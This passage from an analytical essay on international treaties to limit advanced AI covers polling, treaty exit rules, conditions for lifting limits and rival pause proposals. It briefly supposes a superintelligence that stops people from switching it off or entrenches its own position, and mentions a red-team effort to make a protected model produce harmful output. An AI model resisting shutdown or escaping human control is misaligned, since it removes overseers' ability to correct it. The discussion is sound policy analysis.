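Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data on most countries. A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults found 64 per cent opposed to developing superintelligence for now. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the wording creates more uncertainty, because the 64 per cent includes both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who never want superintelligence. In Britain, a YouGov survey of about 2,300 adults for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60 per cent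 supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI.

Neither result measures support for a particular treaty. As Putnam notes, people deciding whether to ratify an agreement have to compare it with having no agreement. A pollster would need to describe the treaty's inspections, costs and other members, then ask whether people prefer it to no treaty. If a quarter of the 64 per cent opposed the treaty because of its inspections, support would fall to 48 per cent.

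Polls can also show when a government isn't following public opinion. For example, the Trump administration opposes any pause, although most Americans in the September 2026 poll favoured an immediate halt. If public opinion determines national AI policy only 20 per cent of the time, instead of the 60 per cent assumed earlier, citizens have 0.2 points of influence at home. The same pact would give them 0.3 points, so they would gain influence if their government signed it.

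A citizens' assembly can show what people think after they have studied a question. Organizers choose the members by lot, and they hear from experts and debate before they vote. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters changed it in a referendum the next year. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI, but only to give advice. An assembly on an AI treaty would probably have more influence if the government promised beforehand to put its recommendations to a vote in parliament or a referendum.

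### Citizens who have no vote

Signing a treaty does little for citizens' influence where the government doesn't answer to them. If public opinion determines none of China's decisions on AI, then tripling China's influence still leaves Chinese citizens with none. They could still be safer under a treaty, but this would be luck in Brian Barry's sense. (Public opinion probably has some effect even in China, since its leaders worry about unrest.)

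Authoritarian leaders may still need approval at home. Putnam writes that ratification "need not be 'democratic' in any normal sense" and cites the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, party leaders, the armed forces and large technology companies could all affect whether the government accepts and carries out an AI treaty. Chinese negotiators might use these groups' objections to demand better terms, but ordinary citizens would gain no influence from that.

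Treaties can change a government from within. Keohane and colleagues note that reporting requirements may strengthen officials more open to outside views, even in China. They also cite substantial evidence that human rights treaties have their strongest effects in new democracies and countries that are becoming democratic, where leaders may want to make reforms harder to reverse. That finding gives little reason to expect similar effects in an established one-party state, particularly under a treaty that requires the state to monitor its own researchers.

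Citizens of a democratic member also have to consider how much power the treaty gives to unelected governments. A treaty without a central regulator would give the Chinese government fewer decisions to block, and American legislators could read the limits the treaty sets before voting on them.

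## Whether an agreement keeps long-run choices open

A treaty on AI would also affect people who are too young to vote on it or not yet born. Their influence depends on how many choices today's governments leave them.

Supporters of a halt fear that superintelligence would remove long-run choices for good. A government may be unable to undo a decision to build it, because the system could stop people from switching it off or make its owners' power permanent. A government that waits can still build it later, so delay is valuable even to people who eventually want superintelligence.

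Opponents fear that the treaty itself could cause lock-in. A body with inspectors in every large data centre could remain after the danger that justified it had passed, and the governments in charge might keep the limits to protect their own positions. A permanent ban on advanced AI would also bind later generations, even if they knew how to build it safely.

Superintelligence seems a more lasting danger to long-run choices than a treaty does. Governments have to keep paying for inspections and enforcing a ban, and a great power can withdraw, whereas a superintelligence that had secured its position would need nobody's consent to keep it. However, a treaty whose inspectors relied on very capable AI might be harder to leave than any earlier one. A treaty's exit rules matter a great deal, because it preserves choice only if it lasts long enough and its limits end at the right time.

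### How treaties end

Finke examined the exit rules of nine agreements on weapons and the environment. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has succeeded. The rules mostly deal with individual members leaving before then.

| Treaty | Planned duration | How a member can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, without giving a reason |
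| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended permanently | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | No end date | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, starting three years after it took effect |
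| Nuclear ban (2017) | No end date | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events; a state at war stays bound until the war ends |

A treaty with no end date isn't necessarily permanent. The United States left the ABM Treaty after 30 years and has left the Paris Agreement twice. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers, ended for all of them after Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, but the others had two years to prepare.

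Where a treaty leaves gaps, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) fills them. Three of its articles would matter most for an AI agreement:

- **Article 54:** A state may leave a treaty, or the members may end it, in the way the treaty itself allows. They may also do so at any time if every member consents.
- **Article 56:** If a treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, no state may leave by itself, unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they may.
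- **Article 62:** A state can't leave merely because circumstances have changed. The change must be one that the members did not foresee. It must also undermine an essential reason for their consent and radically alter what they still have to do.

Finke suggests that a state might be able to invoke Article 62 to leave if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only unforeseen changes, and negotiators would almost certainly foresee this one, as Finke does. Drafters who want members to be able to leave in that situation should write a right to withdraw into the treaty.

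Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of an AI treaty with no exit terms could need every other member's consent to leave, which is close to legal lock-in. But no court could make a nuclear power stay, and the United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

### Four tests for loosening the limits

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have fallen. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving states a plausible way out if they change their minds. Members should be able to verify that it has been met, and it should resemble conditions that worked in earlier treaties.

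He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. His grades are his own judgments:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
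| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

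(For an agreement with no condition, Finke's text rates precedent as low, not medium.)

Preparedness is the most accurate guide to the danger because it covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first result, its members would have loosened the limits too soon.

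Counting incidents is easier, but one database recorded 370 in 2025, so a rule that lifted the limits only after a year without any might keep them in force indefinitely. A government that wanted to prolong the agreement could also stage an incident. Companies have an incentive to end the limits by meeting the wording of a condition without making their systems safe.

Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which the members would have to approve. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. The 1985 ozone convention similarly began with research, but it left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol, while Finke's limits on AI would apply from the start.

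The weak point is the vote after five years. Finke assumes 33 members: China and the NATO countries. If each is 98 per cent likely to accept the proposed conditions, the chance that all 33 accept is only 51 per cent. A government that wants to resume the race could also reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead, which would make it easier to approve conditions but leave the other members without a vote.

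### What an easy exit costs

Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. An easier exit protects each state's freedom to choose, but it makes the agreement less dependable for everyone.

Suppose that a pact between the United States and China cuts the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points if it lasts ten years, but has no effect if it collapses sooner. Each year, each government has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to leave for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as a trade dispute or a change of leader. If both can leave freely, the chance that the pact lasts ten years is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If a stricter rule prevents four in five of those departures, each government's annual chance of leaving falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that the pact lasts ten years rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. The stricter rule therefore raises the expected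 cut in risk from 5.4 percentage points to 12.3.

The stricter rule could also increase risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an outsider starts a dangerous project, and being unable to leave would then add 20 points to the risk, the expected benefit falls by 2 points to 10.3. That is still nearly twice the benefit under the easy exit. The easy exit would be better only if being unable to leave added more than 69 points.

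The example probably understates the damage from an easy exit. A government that thought the pact had only a 36 per cent chance of lasting would keep its research teams together and its chips ready, which would leave its rival less time to respond.

An emergency withdrawal clause is meant to allow only justified withdrawals, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty, the withdrawing state decides for itself what counts as an emergency. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Such a clause therefore mainly restrains governments that care about their reputation.

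The length of notice a member must give before leaving involves a similar trade-off. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider's new site was ready. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, so the site could have been running for eight months before a member could lawfully leave. To stop the outsider, MIRI relies instead on sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks. Finke would drop the exit clause altogether if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

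### Who decides when the limits end

Other proposals give the decision to different people, and they also differ in what happens if those people can't agree.

| Proposal | When the limits would loosen | Who would decide | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | When superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly after decades | At first, the United States and China | The limits stay |
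| Plan A | In steps until 2035, then again from 2040 if the systems are safe | The United States and China | The pause can continue |
| Forethought's convention | After a month, unless delegates extend the pause | Probably the United States | Development resumes |
| A permanent ban | Never, for the most dangerous systems | Nobody | The ban stays |

A government that prefers the result in the last column can get it just by refusing. Under MIRI's draft, it could refuse solely to keep a rival from moving ahead.

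Scher and colleagues don't want their halt to last forever. Finke lists three conditions that their proposal sets for ending it: an expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protections against misuse, and a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. A participant essential to that project would have considerable power to prolong the halt by refusing to join. Scher and colleagues would allow the Executive Council to admit other powerful states but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

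**Plan A**, which Gan's model tested, would allow AI to become much more capable before the pause. *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement, calls the plan a recommendation and says it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the group's scenario.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, while the United States and China raised a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have little say over when the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

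Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that he wasn't sure even a decade would be enough to solve the control problem. If it isn't, the plan permits the pause to continue indefinitely. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no decision procedures. It is unclear what would happen if the United States thought in 2040 that the problem was solved and China disagreed.

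The plan's final step could create lock-in. Once people were very certain that the AI systems shared their aims, they would give the systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Later voters might be unable to take that control back, although elected governments would still make everyday policy. The treaty would have delayed an irreversible decision by about a decade, and its supporters hope the decision would be better informed as a result.

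**Forethought's convention** would postpone negotiations until the danger was closer. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI reaches an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when AI had reached it. Countries that also paused could send delegates to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

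The threshold would have to come before any country became far more powerful than the others, while refusing to supply it with equipment, for example, was still a serious threat. But Forethought expects the United States to make the final decisions and acknowledges that America might soon be strong enough to ignore the results. A month is also very little time to write rules that could last for generations, though delegates could extend it or agree to delay irreversible steps such as claiming resources in space.

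**A permanent ban** would leave nobody to decide whether to lift it. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as someone who thinks people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. If superintelligence would inevitably take control from humans, each generation would have the same reason to refuse it, and a condition for relaxing the ban would only give companies something to lobby for. This argument for a permanent ban is much weaker if researchers might one day learn to control such a system.

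Aguirre's institute organized a less absolute public statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on building superintelligence at least until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support for it. That would give citizens a say, but the statement didn't specify who would measure their support or in which countries.

### Whether a long halt would hold

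The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, mainly because it expects treaties to collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its prediction that even a well-run halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. The group points to the START treaties, which together lasted about thirty years. In the example above, a pact would have a 5 per cent chance of lasting thirty years with the easy exit and a 55 per cent chance with the strict exit.

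Alexander adds that governments can't avoid technical progress forever. The planners assume that a cheating country could conceal about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and estimate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them. Cheating would become easier to hide as chips and training methods improve.

These are good reasons to use the time well, but they don't show that developing more capable AI is the best use of it. The AI Futures Project accepts that a halt would be better if the agreement were stable and if more capable systems increased the danger more than they helped with safety research. In a discussion of the announcement, someone replying on the group's behalf wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

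Plan A also makes its collapse more dangerous. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a renewed race might begin with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little if an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the risk in an ordinary race were only 10 per cent because a shortage of chips would keep progress slow, the extra computing power could raise it much higher.

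One proposal is for each power to place its new data centres where its rival could seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its own new centres before the other could take them, leaving both roughly where they were before the deal. Either country could still leave the agreement, but doing so would be very expensive.

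Destroying the new data centres might become too expensive. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest depend on a citizens' dividend tied to the amount of computing power, so losing the data centres would wipe out much of the population's income. A government might tolerate serious violations by its rival rather than accept that loss, and voters might find that the agreement's emergency exit could not be used in practice.

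### The cost of waiting

Even a halt that held perfectly could last too long. Superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Alexander argues that delay makes AI safer but leaves more time for such disasters to happen, so at some point waiting does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries.

A simple calculation shows how such a date could arise. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that safety research halves this risk every five years, and that other disasters add 0.2 points of risk a year until superintelligence arrives and removes them. After a delay of *t* years, the total risk is roughly

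20 × 2^(−*t*/5) + 0.2 × *t* per cent.

The total risk is lowest after a delay of about 19 years, at 5.2 per cent. If safety research takes ten years to halve the risk, the best delay is about 28 years. If safety research makes no progress, waiting only adds risk, and the choice is between accepting the 20 per cent risk now and giving up superintelligence altogether.

The usual reply is that governments can end a delay that turns out to be too long, but can't undo a catastrophe. The calculation partly supports this, since waiting 50 years, far longer than the best delay, leaves a total risk of about 10 per cent, half the risk of building immediately. But the reply assumes that governments would be able to end the delay. If a treaty needs unanimous consent to loosen its limits, a single state could block that, which makes such a treaty risky even for people who favour a long halt.

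Plan A's supporters think AI at the level of top human experts might cure many diseases without superintelligence, so they hope to avoid most of the deaths that slower medical progress would cause. Alexander hopes for cancer cures by 2035, but this is not a forecast based on medical evidence.

A halt to advanced AI development can keep humanity's long-run choices open, but people who die during it lose their own, and that loss is as irreversible as any lock-in. These people can at least vote against a halt, whereas the future generations whose choices it would protect have no vote.
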